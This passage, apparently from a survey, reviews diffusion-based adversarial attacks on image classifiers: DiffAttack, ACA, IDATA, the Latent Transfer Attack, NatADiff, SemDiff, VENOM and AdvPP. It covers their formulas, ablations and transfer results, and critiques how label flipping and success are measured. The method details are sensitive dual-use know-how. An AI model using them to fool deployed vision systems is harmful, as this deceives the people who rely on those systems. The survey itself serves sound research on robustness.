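$$L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) - \lambda\, d(x, x_{\text{adv}})$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss for the correct label $y$, $d$ is a penalty for differences from the photograph, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. DiffAttack updates $\delta$ 30 times, with a full run of denoising for each update.

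AdvDiff pushes the picture at every step, using only the gradient at that step. The recipe above makes one change and takes account of everything that the later steps will do to it. If the denoiser would erase a change, that change doesn't raise the loss, and the updates favour others. The chain rule gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_\tau^{\top} J_{\tau-1}^{\top} \cdots J_1^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_0} L$$

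where $J_t$ holds the derivatives of denoising step $t$. To multiply by each $J_t$, the software needs the values inside the noise-prediction network at that step, and it normally stores them for all $\tau$ steps. Memory use therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as Pan, Chen and colleagues found in *IDATA* (2026).

### How far to invert

The first denoising steps after pure noise set a picture's layout, and the last ones fill in its details. After a shallow inversion, the latent still contains most of the photograph, so $\delta$ can do little to mislead the classifier, whereas after a deep inversion it can redraw the object.

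Most of these papers measure closeness with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the features of two pictures inside a trained network. Identical pictures score 0. In the journal version of the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues inverted photographs for 10 steps of a 20-step schedule and got an LPIPS of 0.372. Inverting for 5 steps lowered it to 0.142, before they added any other protection for the picture's structure.

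How far the picture changes depends on how much noise the inversion reaches, and memory use depends on the number of steps. When Chen and colleagues kept the five inverted steps but shortened the whole schedule to ten, the inversion again went halfway to noise, and the structure of the pictures changed completely. An attacker can save memory by taking fewer, longer steps, but inversion relies on neighbouring steps differing little, so longer steps should make the reconstruction less accurate.

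Pan and colleagues chose their inversion depth by limiting LPIPS to 0.14. On a 50-step schedule, shallower inversions transferred less well and 24 steps exceeded the limit, so they used 20. That is 40% of the way to noise, compared with 25% for DiffAttack. They can probably go deeper because their attack penalises LPIPS directly.

There is also a theoretical bound on the effect of depth. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, consider an attack that adds random noise to the latent instead of inverting it. If the noise has variance $\sigma_\tau^2$ and the latent has $n$ numbers, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the regenerated latent $\hat z_0$ satisfies

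$$\|z_0 - \hat z_0\|^2 \le \sigma_\tau^2\big(C\sigma_\tau^2 + n + 2\sqrt{-n\ln\eta} - 2\ln\eta\big)$$

The constant $C$ limits the size of the network's scaled noise prediction. The right-hand side grows with the noise, which agrees with the experiments, but it is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a deeper attack must move the latent further. The distance between latents also doesn't measure how different the pictures look to people.

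### DiffAttack: disturbing one kind of attention and preserving another

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, the network compares a query, computed from the features at each location in the picture, with a key computed from each word of the prompt:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ are the queries, the rows of $K$ are the keys, and $d_k$ is the length of each row. Each word's column of $A$ forms a map of the picture. The map for "pineapple" is strongest where the pineapple is, so the diffusion model can locate objects even though it was trained to generate pictures.

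DiffAttack uses this ability as a second surrogate. It takes the name of the photograph's true class as the prompt, averages the attention maps over all the denoising steps, and lowers the variance of the average. A map with no variance is flat, so the diffusion model no longer connects the word with any particular part of the picture. Chen and colleagues hoped that a picture that misleads the diffusion model this way would also mislead unfamiliar classifiers.

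Self-attention uses the same formula, but both the queries and the keys come from the picture. Its maps record which locations resemble one another, and so capture the layout. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the latent, denoises it alongside the altered one, and penalises the squared difference between their self-attention maps $S^{\text{fix}}$ and $S$. The full quantity to minimise is

$$-10\,L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + 10{,}000\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) + 100\,\|S - S^{\text{fix}}\|^2$$

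where $\bar A$ is the averaged cross-attention map. Before the attack starts, DiffAttack also tunes the input that stands for an empty prompt, so that the unaltered latent reproduces the photograph more exactly.

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers, which on average labelled 89.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack lowered the other ten classifiers' average accuracy to 39.2%. The best pixel attack in the comparison lowered it to 40.9% and changed the photographs' appearance slightly more, with an LPIPS of 0.157 against DiffAttack's 0.137. With the newer ConvNeXt as the surrogate, the same pixel attack lowered accuracy to 20.5% and DiffAttack to 22.2%, although the pixel attack's pictures looked less like ordinary photographs by an automatic measure.

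The attention loss contributes little. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the other classifiers were 70.0% accurate when DiffAttack used neither a prompt nor the attention loss. Adding the prompt lowered this to 66.5%, and then adding the attention loss lowered it only to 65.4%. The diffusion model mattered more. When Chen and colleagues removed it and changed the pixels directly, by at most 16 brightness levels, accuracy was 74.5%.

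The self-attention penalty and the better reconstruction kept the image closer to the original, lowering LPIPS from 0.142 to 0.131 and then to 0.126. These gains are also small compared with the effect of halving the inversion depth. In a separate test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structure controls cut the other classifiers' accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised LPIPS from 0.150 to 0.279. Without those controls, DiffAttack was barely better than a well-tuned combination of three pixel methods, which cut accuracy to 26.2% at an LPIPS of 0.295.

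They also tried changing the embedded prompt instead of the latent. This fooled Inception-v3 about equally often, but the other classifiers kept 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% when the latent was changed. They say this is because changing the text affects the meaning of the whole picture and gives little control over any one area.

Chen and colleagues noticed that a rival attack, which changes colours, succeeded far more often on photographs of birds than on their other two datasets. Colour distinguishes many bird species, so the attack may have changed the species shown in some of those pictures, making their original labels wrong.

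### ACA: searching the latent space with an approximate gradient

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2023), from a separate team at Fudan University and Tencent, introduces Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). Chen et al. assume that a generative model can map natural images onto a low-dimensional manifold, a kind of curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. ACA maps a photograph onto this surface and moves it along in a direction that raises the classifier's loss. Chen et al. argue that every point on the surface should be photorealistic because the model learned the surface from natural images.

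That argument concerns only realism. Two points on the surface can show quite different things, so moving along it doesn't guarantee that the image stays close to the original or keeps its true label. The argument also assumes that the altered latent stays on the surface, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, found signs that it doesn't. The network's noise predictions for altered and unaltered latents drifted further apart as denoising went on.

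ACA changes the latent at the noisy end of the chain, so an exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. *SCA* (2024), which describes a later attack of the same type, reports that this calculation overflows memory. ACA uses a shortcut, the skip gradient, which *SCOOTER* (2025) describes as an approximation of the gradients through the complete denoising process. It comes from the formula for the clean-image estimate, applied here to latents:

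$$ \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This treats the predicted noise as a constant, although it depends on $z_t$. The product of the matrices $J_t$ then reduces to a single number. The attacker calculates the gradient at the finished latent, multiplies it by that number and applies it to the noisy latent. As with AdvDiff's change to the starting noise, the attacker ignores how the denoising steps will alter the update's direction, and over so many steps the effect may be considerable.

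The shortcut saves memory, but the attack still has to denoise the picture for every update. Wang and colleagues timed ACA at more than 200 seconds per image and DiffAttack at 29.9 seconds.

Chen et al. reported that ACA beat earlier attacks by an average of 13.3% to 50.4% on normally trained models. Later tests were less favourable. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Pan et al. found that ACA and DiffAttack transferred about equally well, but ACA changed the original images more, with an LPIPS distance of 0.378 against DiffAttack's 0.137. This would not be a flaw if the images only had to look real, but Wang et al. described some of ACA's images as fundamentally altered.

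### IDATA: an exactly reversible chain

Pan and colleagues wanted the exact gradient without the memory cost. Their attack, IDATA, adapts a method called EDICT, which other researchers designed for reconstructing photographs accurately. It keeps two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and uses each copy to predict the noise in the other. One denoising step is

$$u^x = a_t z^x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y_t), \qquad u^y = a_t z^y_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x)$$

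$$z^x_{t-1} = p\,u^x + (1-p)\,u^y, \qquad z^y_{t-1} = p\,u^y + (1-p)\,z^x_{t-1}$$

The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the same as in an ordinary DDIM step. The second line mixes the copies slightly, with $p = 0.93$, to keep them from diverging.

This inversion is exact apart from rounding because the input to each network prediction is already known, whereas ordinary inversion has to approximate the prediction at $z_t$. Given the pair at step $t-1$, the last equation gives $u^y$ and the one before it gives $u^x$. Evaluating $\epsilon_\theta(u^x)$ then gives $z^y_t$, and evaluating $\epsilon_\theta(z^y_t)$ gives $z^x_t$.

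IDATA therefore doesn't need to store the whole chain. At each step of the backward pass, it rebuilds the latents, recomputes the network's internal values, uses them for the gradient and discards them. Peak memory fell from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB and no longer grows with depth, but the method requires extra computation. The attack doesn't strictly need exact reversibility, because a standard technique called checkpointing could save a similar amount of memory with an ordinary chain by storing only the small latent after each step and recomputing the rest.

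IDATA also limits the change to low frequencies, or patterns that vary slowly across the picture. A Haar wavelet transform splits the latent into a coarse grid, where each number is a scaled average of a block of four cells, and three grids that record the differences within the blocks. IDATA adds $\delta$ only to the coarse grid, so all four cells in a block shift by the same amount and $\delta$ has a quarter as many numbers to adjust. To motivate this, Pan and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the coarse grid and the other three grids separately. The coarse grid preserved shapes and overall structure, while the other three preserved local texture that became less meaningful as the noise increased.

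The comparison uses the same type of 1,000-photograph set as the DiffAttack paper. The table gives the average success rate against the ten classifiers other than the surrogate, with LPIPS in brackets. The published averages for Inception-v3 include the surrogate itself, so the Inception-v3 figures below are recalculated from the results for individual classifiers.

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
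|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9% (0.137) | 60.5% (0.378) | 62.7% (0.133) |
| Inception-v3 | 34.6% (0.130) | 36.7% (0.390) | 37.6% (0.129) |
| Swin-B | 61.2% (0.138) | 64.2% (0.378) | 65.0% (0.128) |
| Mixer-B | 53.1% (0.139) | 55.2% (0.386) | 56.6% (below 0.14) |

These rates count every wrong answer, and the classifiers got 10.6% of the photographs wrong even without an attack. IDATA has the highest rate with every surrogate, but it beats the next-best attack in the full comparison by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Its low LPIPS is weaker evidence than it seems that the altered photographs stay close to the originals, because the attack penalises LPIPS while it adjusts $\delta$, so a measure not used in the attack would be a fairer test.

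Results for the same attack can differ between laboratories by much more than that lead. Wang and colleagues also ran ACA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, on nearly the same set of classifiers, and got an average success rate of 62.3%, compared with 36.7% from Pan and colleagues' figures. Their LPIPS for ACA was also higher, at 0.713 compared with 0.390, so the two groups were probably running the attack at different strengths. Neither success rates nor LPIPS scores can be safely compared across papers.

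The two parts of IDATA had quite different effects when Pan and colleagues switched them on separately:

| Reversible chain | Low-frequency limit | Success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Yes | No | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

The reversible chain saves memory and leaves the success rate almost unchanged. The frequency limit keeps the pictures closer to their originals but lowers the success rate by 2.3 to 2.7 points. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the limit improves transfer. It might still help at a fixed LPIPS, since the closer match leaves room for a stronger change, but the table doesn't hold LPIPS constant.

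### Is the denoising necessary?

The Latent Transfer Attack, from Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leaves out the diffusion process altogether. It uses only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. The attacker encodes the photograph, changes the clean latent and decodes it, with no inversion and no denoising. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[L\big(f(g(\mathcal{D}(z))), y\big)\big] + \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\!\big(0,\ |x_{\text{adv},i} - x_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

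The first term averages the classifier's loss over random resizings and crops $g$, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact way of preparing the image. The second is a soft pixel limit, which penalises but doesn't forbid changing any of the $N$ pixel values by more than $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The attack makes 150 updates to the latent and blurs the accumulated change after every tenth.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 89.9%, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. These averages include ResNet-50 itself, and without it they are 88.7% and 45.9%. The table also shows results for P2FA, the strongest pixel attack in the comparison, and for only encoding and decoding each photograph.

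| Method | Success | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 0.118 | 26.0 | 0.843 | 34.6 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 0.124 | 23.3 | 0.757 | 49.0 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 0.235 | 22.3 | 0.742 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 0.232 | 26.9 | 0.765 | 121.1 |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns. Both are higher when two pictures are more alike. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the feature statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better. DiffAttack's LPIPS is barely above that of encoding and decoding alone, while the Latent Transfer Attack's is almost twice as high. In a small test, eight people judged 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's pictures to be unmodified, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's.

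The soft limit does not make this a norm-bounded attack. If every pixel value stayed within 16/255 of the original, PSNR would be at least $20\log_{10}(255/16) \approx 24.0$. The average PSNR of 22.3 corresponds to a typical error of about 20/255, so at least some of the pictures exceed the limit substantially. Shaar and colleagues also varied the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, and the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, whereas a strictly enforced limit would have changed it more.

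High transfer evidently does not require denoising. When Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model from DiffAttack as a control, they removed the encoder and decoder along with the denoising, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had helped. The decoder alone may account for much of the benefit, because it turns a small change in the latent into a smooth change in the picture.

It is harder to tell whether denoising helps keep a picture close to the original. DiffAttack's pictures are much closer than the Latent Transfer Attack's, but DiffAttack also makes fewer and smaller updates and penalises changes in layout. In the component tests, even the version of the Latent Transfer Attack that changed pictures least had an LPIPS of 0.203, with a success rate of 81.9%, so the two attacks can't be compared at equal closeness. A fair test would run the same optimiser with and without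 the denoising steps and compare success at the same LPIPS.

Optimising the latent without blurring, random transformations or a pixel limit gave 96.8% success and an LPIPS of 0.369. Adding only the blurring lowered these to 82.0% and 0.204. Smoother changes transferred less well within this attack, as within IDATA, even though Shaar and colleagues attribute its good transfer to smooth, low-frequency changes. They may be right when the attack is compared with pixel attacks. Blurring also makes the change smaller, so frequency may not be the only cause of the drop.

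### Other places to make the change

Wang and colleagues alter the latent at each of 12 successive denoising steps, whereas the recipe puts all of the change into one latent before denoising. At every step, their attack simulates the rest of the denoising to obtain a gradient, removes the part that points along the predicted noise, and moves the latent. It then resets the mean and spread of each latent channel to those of the unaltered photograph at the same step, which is meant to stop small errors from accumulating. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack had a success rate of 66.6% at an LPIPS of 0.197, compared with 60.4% at 0.237 for DiffAttack in the same tests. It took 21.6 seconds per image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate was more than 20 points higher than DiffAttack's but lower than that of ACA, whose images differed much more from the originals.

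TRAIL changes the diffusion model instead of the latent. For each photograph, Xue and colleagues adjust the weights of the noise-prediction network so that its output misleads the surrogate but stays close to the photograph in squared pixel error. They then add noise to the photograph and denoise it with the adjusted network, using the surrogate's gradient to guide each step. To save memory, they run the denoising without gradients up to a randomly chosen step, estimate the clean picture directly from there, and send the gradient back only through that estimate. All these attacks need a surrogate's gradient, but AdvDiffEdit (2026) edits a photograph using only the victim model's decisions, which suits an attacker who can submit images but has no gradients.

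## Changing what the picture shows: class features, attributes and prompts

A classifier can mislabel a picture because of something anyone can see in it, such as a snowbank beside a school bus. Some attacks try to cause such errors deliberately by changing the visible content, and rely on people still giving the picture its intended label. Most of these attacks generate a new picture, so there is no original to stay close to, and the main risk is that the picture no longer shows what its intended label describes.

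### NatADiff: adding features of the wrong class

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to imitate the errors that classifiers make on ordinary photographs. They used ResNet-50's gradient to find which parts of the pictures caused three such errors. In two of them, the gradient was concentrated on the bus and the roadside snowbanks when ResNet-50 labelled a school bus as a snowplough, and on the snail and its shadow when it labelled a snail as a cockroach. They infer that the classifier had learned to associate vehicles beside snowbanks with snowploughs, and dark ovals with cockroaches. A generated picture containing such a cue should also mislead other classifiers that have learned the same association.

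Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a burger, $y$, that the classifier labels as a banana, $y_a$. At each step, NatADiff predicts the noise without a prompt, with the prompt "burger" and with the prompt "banana and burger". Subtracting the prediction without a prompt from each of the others gives two directions, $v_y$ towards burgers and $v_{y\cap y_a}$ towards pictures that combine burgers and bananas. The sampler then uses

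$$\hat\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \omega(1-\mu)\,v_y + \rho\mu\,v_{y\cap y_a} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$$

where $g$ comes from the surrogate classifier's gradient and $s$ is the guidance scale. The mixing weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. Collins and colleagues set both $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5, so at their usual $\mu = 0.2$ the prompts pull four fifths towards the burger and one fifth towards the combination. That pull comes from the diffusion model alone, and the features it adds are not tailored to any one classifier. At $\mu = 0$ the combination drops out, leaving guidance of AdvDiff's kind.

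To calculate $g$, NatADiff applies $K$ transformations $T_i$, such as crops, rotations and shifts, to the estimated clean picture. It averages the classifier's raw scores $h$ over the results and takes the gradient of the wrong label's log-probability:

$$g = \frac{G}{\|G\|}, \qquad G = \nabla_{z_t} \log \sigma_{y_a}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h\big(T_i(\hat x_0)\big)\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{y_a}$ turns the averaged scores into a probability for the wrong label. As in the test by Shen and colleagues, averaging weakens invisible perturbations but keeps visible features, such as a banana's yellow curve. Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the push from shrinking as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label.

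All this steering can carry the sample away from anything the diffusion model would normally produce. NatADiff therefore repeats some of the steps. After denoising from $z_t$ to $z_{t-1}$, it adds noise again,

$$z_t = \sqrt{r}\,z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-r}\,\epsilon, \qquad r = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

and denoises the result, for a total of five passes at each step between noise levels 800 and 500. Each pass gives the denoiser another chance to remove distortions while the layout can still change. It also raises the number of denoising steps from 200 to about 440. If the finished picture fails to fool the surrogate, NatADiff starts again with a larger $s$, for up to five attempts. An average picture took 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 for AdvDiff's guidance.

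The attacker can also choose a wrong label that is easy to reach. NatADiff compares the class names using CLIP, a model that represents text and pictures in a shared space, and picks the class closest in meaning to the true one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate from 56.8% to 68.2%. Similar classes also need less distortion. Random wrong labels worked badly against ViT-H. They produced visible artefacts, which Collins and colleagues say artificially inflated the success rate. However, choosing a similar class may produce only a trivial error, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog.

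### What the mixing weight and the transformations contribute

Collins and colleagues varied $\mu$, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen wrong labels. In the table, the average excludes the surrogate, and FID measures the distance from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| $\mu$ | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success against eight other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 46.7% | 67.7 |
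| 0.1 | 95.4% | 48.2% | 63.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 55.4% | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 60.9% | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 |

By these figures there is no trade-off, since a higher $\mu$ gives more transfer and, on the whole, more realistic pictures. This is because at high values of $\mu$ some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong class had completely replaced the true one. FID can't detect this, because a good picture of a banana is just as realistic as a good picture of a burger. Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after inspecting pictures by hand and finding neither problem at that value. It also gave the closest match to a collection of natural photographs that classifiers get wrong, although the differences were small. The best value seemed to vary between pairs of classes.

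Raising the guidance scale $s$ also improves transfer, but it makes the pictures less realistic, whereas raising $\mu$ makes them less likely to match their label. In runs of 50 pictures each, increasing $s$ from 20 to 200 raised success against ResNet-50 from 38% to 96%, and average success against the other eight classifiers from 33% to 63%. FID worsened from 233.5 to 319.0, though both values are high partly because FID is inflated for such small sets.

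The transformations also make the pictures less realistic. Without them, average success against the other eight classifiers fell from 51.8% to 42.4%, but FID improved from 66.5 to 56.7. At the chosen settings, they increased transfer more than the mixing did, since raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.2 added only about five points. The wording of the combined prompt mattered less. Eight versions, such as "banana next to burger" and "burger behind banana", gave average success rates between 54.7% and 62.4%, with 150 pictures for each.

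Collins and colleagues also plotted ResNet-50's internal features for 12 pairs of classes. They found that NatADiff's pictures clustered between the real pictures of the true class and those of the wrong class, and took this as evidence that the guidance reaches the boundary between the two classes. But the plots show only how the attacked classifier represents the pictures, not whether a person would see a burger, a banana or both.

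### SemDiff: adjusting named attributes

In NatADiff, the diffusion model determines which features of the wrong class appear in the image. In *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from AdvDiff's), the attacker lists the permitted changes instead. For a picture of a dog that the attacker wants the victim model to label as a cat, the list is a happy expression, cat-like fur, a short snout and pointed ears.

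SemDiff makes these changes in the deepest layer of the noise-prediction network, where the features describe content more than fine detail. For each attribute $i$, a small network $F_i$ learns what to add to those features, $h_t$. It is trained so that the change in the picture matches, in CLIP's space, the change from a phrase such as "face" to "smiling face". The training also penalises other changes to the picture and rewards wrong answers from the victim model, so even an attribute such as "smiling" becomes partly adversarial.

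To generate a picture, SemDiff adds $\sum_i w_{i,t} F_i(h_t, t)$ to the features and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L\big(f(\hat x_0), y_a\big) + \lambda_1 L\big(f_{\text{aux}}(\hat x_0), y\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_{i,t}|$$

The first term rewards the wrong label from the victim $f$, the second rewards the true label from an auxiliary classifier $f_{\text{aux}}$, and the third keeps the weights small. Fooling the victim by changing only one attribute usually takes a large weight, which can visibly distort the picture, so SemDiff changes several attributes slightly. A negative weight reverses the change, for example making a face older instead of younger.

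The changes happen early in sampling, while the content is still forming. SemDiff can start earlier than AdvDiff because it gives the victim model an estimate of the clean picture. It alters only the part of each DDIM step that contains this estimate, because changes to both parts would largely cancel out.

In tests with 1,000 pictures per attack, SemDiff succeeded about as often as AdvDiff. Against ResNet-50, it succeeded with 95.4% of the dogs and 98.4% of a set of churches, compared with 96.9% and 98.9% for AdvDiff. Both reached 100% on faces. SemDiff's advantage was in realism, with a lower FID in seven of the eight combinations of task and victim, for example 26.4 against 30.5 for the dogs with ResNet-50. The exception was the churches with a vision transformer as the victim.

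None of these measures tests whether an image keeps its intended label, and some of the attributes could change that label. A dog with a cat's fur, snout and ears has lost much of what makes it look like a dog. Other attributes leave the subject recognisable, such as night, age and wooden construction for churches, or the fog and rain that SemDiff uses for arbitrary ImageNet classes. In the face task, the attack aims for faces that look female but that the victim model labels male, yet the attributes include a strong jawline and bushy eyebrows. Because a generated face doesn't belong to a real person, only viewers' judgements can determine whether it still has its intended label.

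The auxiliary classifier is supposed to prevent such label changes. Dai, Liu and colleagues assume that its errors are relatively unrelated to the victim's, but successful transfer attacks show that classifiers often make the same mistakes. The attack also optimises against the auxiliary classifier, which could therefore label a picture a dog even if the picture doesn't show a convincing one. The GAN attack by Song and colleagues had a similar safeguard, yet people rejected around half of its pictures of the digit 1.

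### VENOM: prompt and attack in one run

With VENOM, the attacker describes the picture in words and may also name the wrong label. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, combine text-to-image generation and the attack in a single denoising run. After each step in the later part of the run, VENOM decodes the latent $z$ into a picture $x$ and applies

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,\nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x), \qquad z \leftarrow z + s\,v$$

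With $\beta = 0.5$, half of each push comes from earlier gradients, which smooths out sudden changes of direction. VENOM also stops pushing once the victim gives the wrong label, and resumes if later denoising restores the correct one. After two failed runs, it keeps pushing regardless of the label.

The switch accounts for most of the gain in picture quality. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured FID between the attacked pictures and pictures generated from the same noise without an attack. Adding the switch alone lowered FID from 36.1 to 15.1, while adding the smoothing alone lowered it only to 32.5. Success against ResNet-50 stayed between 98.8% and 99.8% in every version. Continuing an attack after it fools the target model doesn't improve success against that model, but it can help in other settings. With the switch alone, success against a purification defence fell from 50.7% to 43.7%.

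The complete attack fooled ResNet-50 with 99.2% of pictures, at an LPIPS distance of only 0.058 from the unattacked versions. The prompt therefore determines what the picture shows, and the attack changes little that people would notice, so the label stays correct. However, VENOM's pictures transferred less well than AdvDiff's. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher transfer rates of rival attacks to invalid pictures. They say AdvDiffuser and SD-NAE, an attack that alters the numerical representation of the prompt, distorted the content or produced the wrong object in nearly half of cases.

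| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.2% | 57.3% | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4% | 41.1% | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 60.7% | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| VENOM | 99.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% | 50.8% |

The table supports their complaint. An attack that uses ResNet-50's gradient should work best against ResNet-50, yet SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser succeeded more often against two classifiers they never used. If every column counts success in the same way, many of those errors probably come from pictures that don't show what they are supposed to. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues conclude that only success against the surrogate is reliable unless people first remove the invalid pictures. But a picture that really shows the wrong class also counts as a success against the surrogate, so invalid pictures need to be removed before measuring that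 success too.

Generated pictures also cause errors without any attack. Stable Diffusion generates pictures of the wrong thing for ambiguous class names such as "drake", so Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues kept only the 466 ImageNet labels whose generated pictures ResNet-50 recognised in an initial test. ResNet-50 still misclassified 28% of the unattacked pictures with these labels, compared with 60% with all 1,000. This background error probably accounts for some of the apparent transfer in the table.

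The same may be true of NatADiff. Collins and colleagues report an average error of 5.7% on unaltered photographs, but NatADiff's pictures don't start from photographs. With ViT-H as the surrogate and the weakest guidance scale they tried, all nine classifiers got between 24% and 34% of the pictures wrong, with ViT-H itself at 30%. The gradient apparently contributed little to those errors. Measuring how often each classifier misclassifies pictures generated without an attack would show how much the attack added to the success rate.

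### AdvPP: a density for what keeps the meaning

NatADiff, SemDiff and VENOM each protect the label indirectly, through a prompt, a penalty or a switch. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe the aim itself as a probability distribution. Their method, AdvPP, starts from an original picture $x_{\text{ori}}$ and draws samples from a product of two densities:

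$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_a)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The density $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high where the victim gives the wrong label, and $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high where the picture keeps the original's meaning. Conventional attacks fit this scheme. If $p_{\text{vic}} \propto e^{-c_2 L}$ and $p_{\text{dis}} \propto e^{-c_1 D}$, where $L$ is the loss for the wrong label and $D$ is a distance from the original, then

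$$-\log p_{\text{adv}}(x) = c_2 L(x) + c_1 D(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + \text{constant}$$

which is the weighted sum that many attacks minimise. With squared $L_2$ distance, $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian centred on the original. It treats every change of the same size as equally harmful to the meaning, although Sharif and colleagues had shown that changes of equal $L_2$ size can affect people's answers very differently.

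Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generative model trained to produce variations of the original picture. One method trains the model on many copies of the picture, transformed in ways that should not alter its meaning, such as resizing, rotating and gently warping a digit. The other fine-tunes an existing diffusion model on the single picture.

For a diffusion model with $T$ steps, AdvPP divides $p_{\text{vic}}$ into $T$ equal factors and evaluates one at each step on the estimated clean picture. A linear approximation turns each step into ordinary classifier guidance with a scale of $c/T$, where $c$ is the weight on the victim's loss. AdvPP differs from AdvDiff mainly in the model it steers, which has learned variations of a particular picture, whereas AdvDiff's model can draw any mushroom.

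Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPP gets past defended classifiers more often than earlier attacks, and that people find its changes hard to detect even though many pixels change substantially. How well AdvPP preserves the label depends on how well $p_{\text{dis}}$ represents meaning. If the permitted transformations include large rotations, for example, a 6 can become a 9 while $p_{\text{dis}}$ remains high. Multiplying the two densities adds their logarithms, so with a large enough $c$ the sampler can also give up some of the original's meaning to fool the victim.

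Their samples also show how a label can begin to change. They drew digits from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone, without an original image to constrain the result. The samples were indistinct shapes with an ordinary classifier, but clearly readable digits with a classifier trained on attacked digits. The more a classifier relies on the features that people use, the more an attack has to draw those features to fool it. Zhang and colleagues found traces of both digits in samples from the product of the two densities, so they designed the densities to minimize this unnatural overlap.

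### Label flipping

If an attack turns a picture of a burger into a picture of a banana, a classifier that labels it a banana is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. Such changes also raise the transfer rate, because other accurate classifiers will label the picture a banana too.

To measure label flipping, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 randomly selected NatADiff pictures, made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and $\mu = 0.2$. Untrained people often don't know ImageNet's finer categories, so the pictures came from 148 classes that are easy to recognise. For each picture, participants said whether it contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. They chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

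Collins and colleagues add the last two figures to get a flip rate of 9%, which they call comparable to the roughly 10% reported for AdvDiff. Strictly, only the 7% are flips, though pictures that show neither class also fail to preserve the label. AdvDiff's figure comes from the earlier test with handwritten digits, where participants had a different task, so the similar percentages don't mean the two attacks preserve labels equally well.

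A flip rate of 9% has more effect on transfer than on success against the surrogate. If all the flipped pictures count as successes, removing them lowers the success rate against ResNet-50 from 96.9% to about 88%, and the average against the other eight classifiers from 51.8% to about 43%. Flips could therefore make up a sixth of the apparent transfer. This calculation is rough because the participants saw pictures with both random and similar wrong labels, while the success rates are for random labels only.

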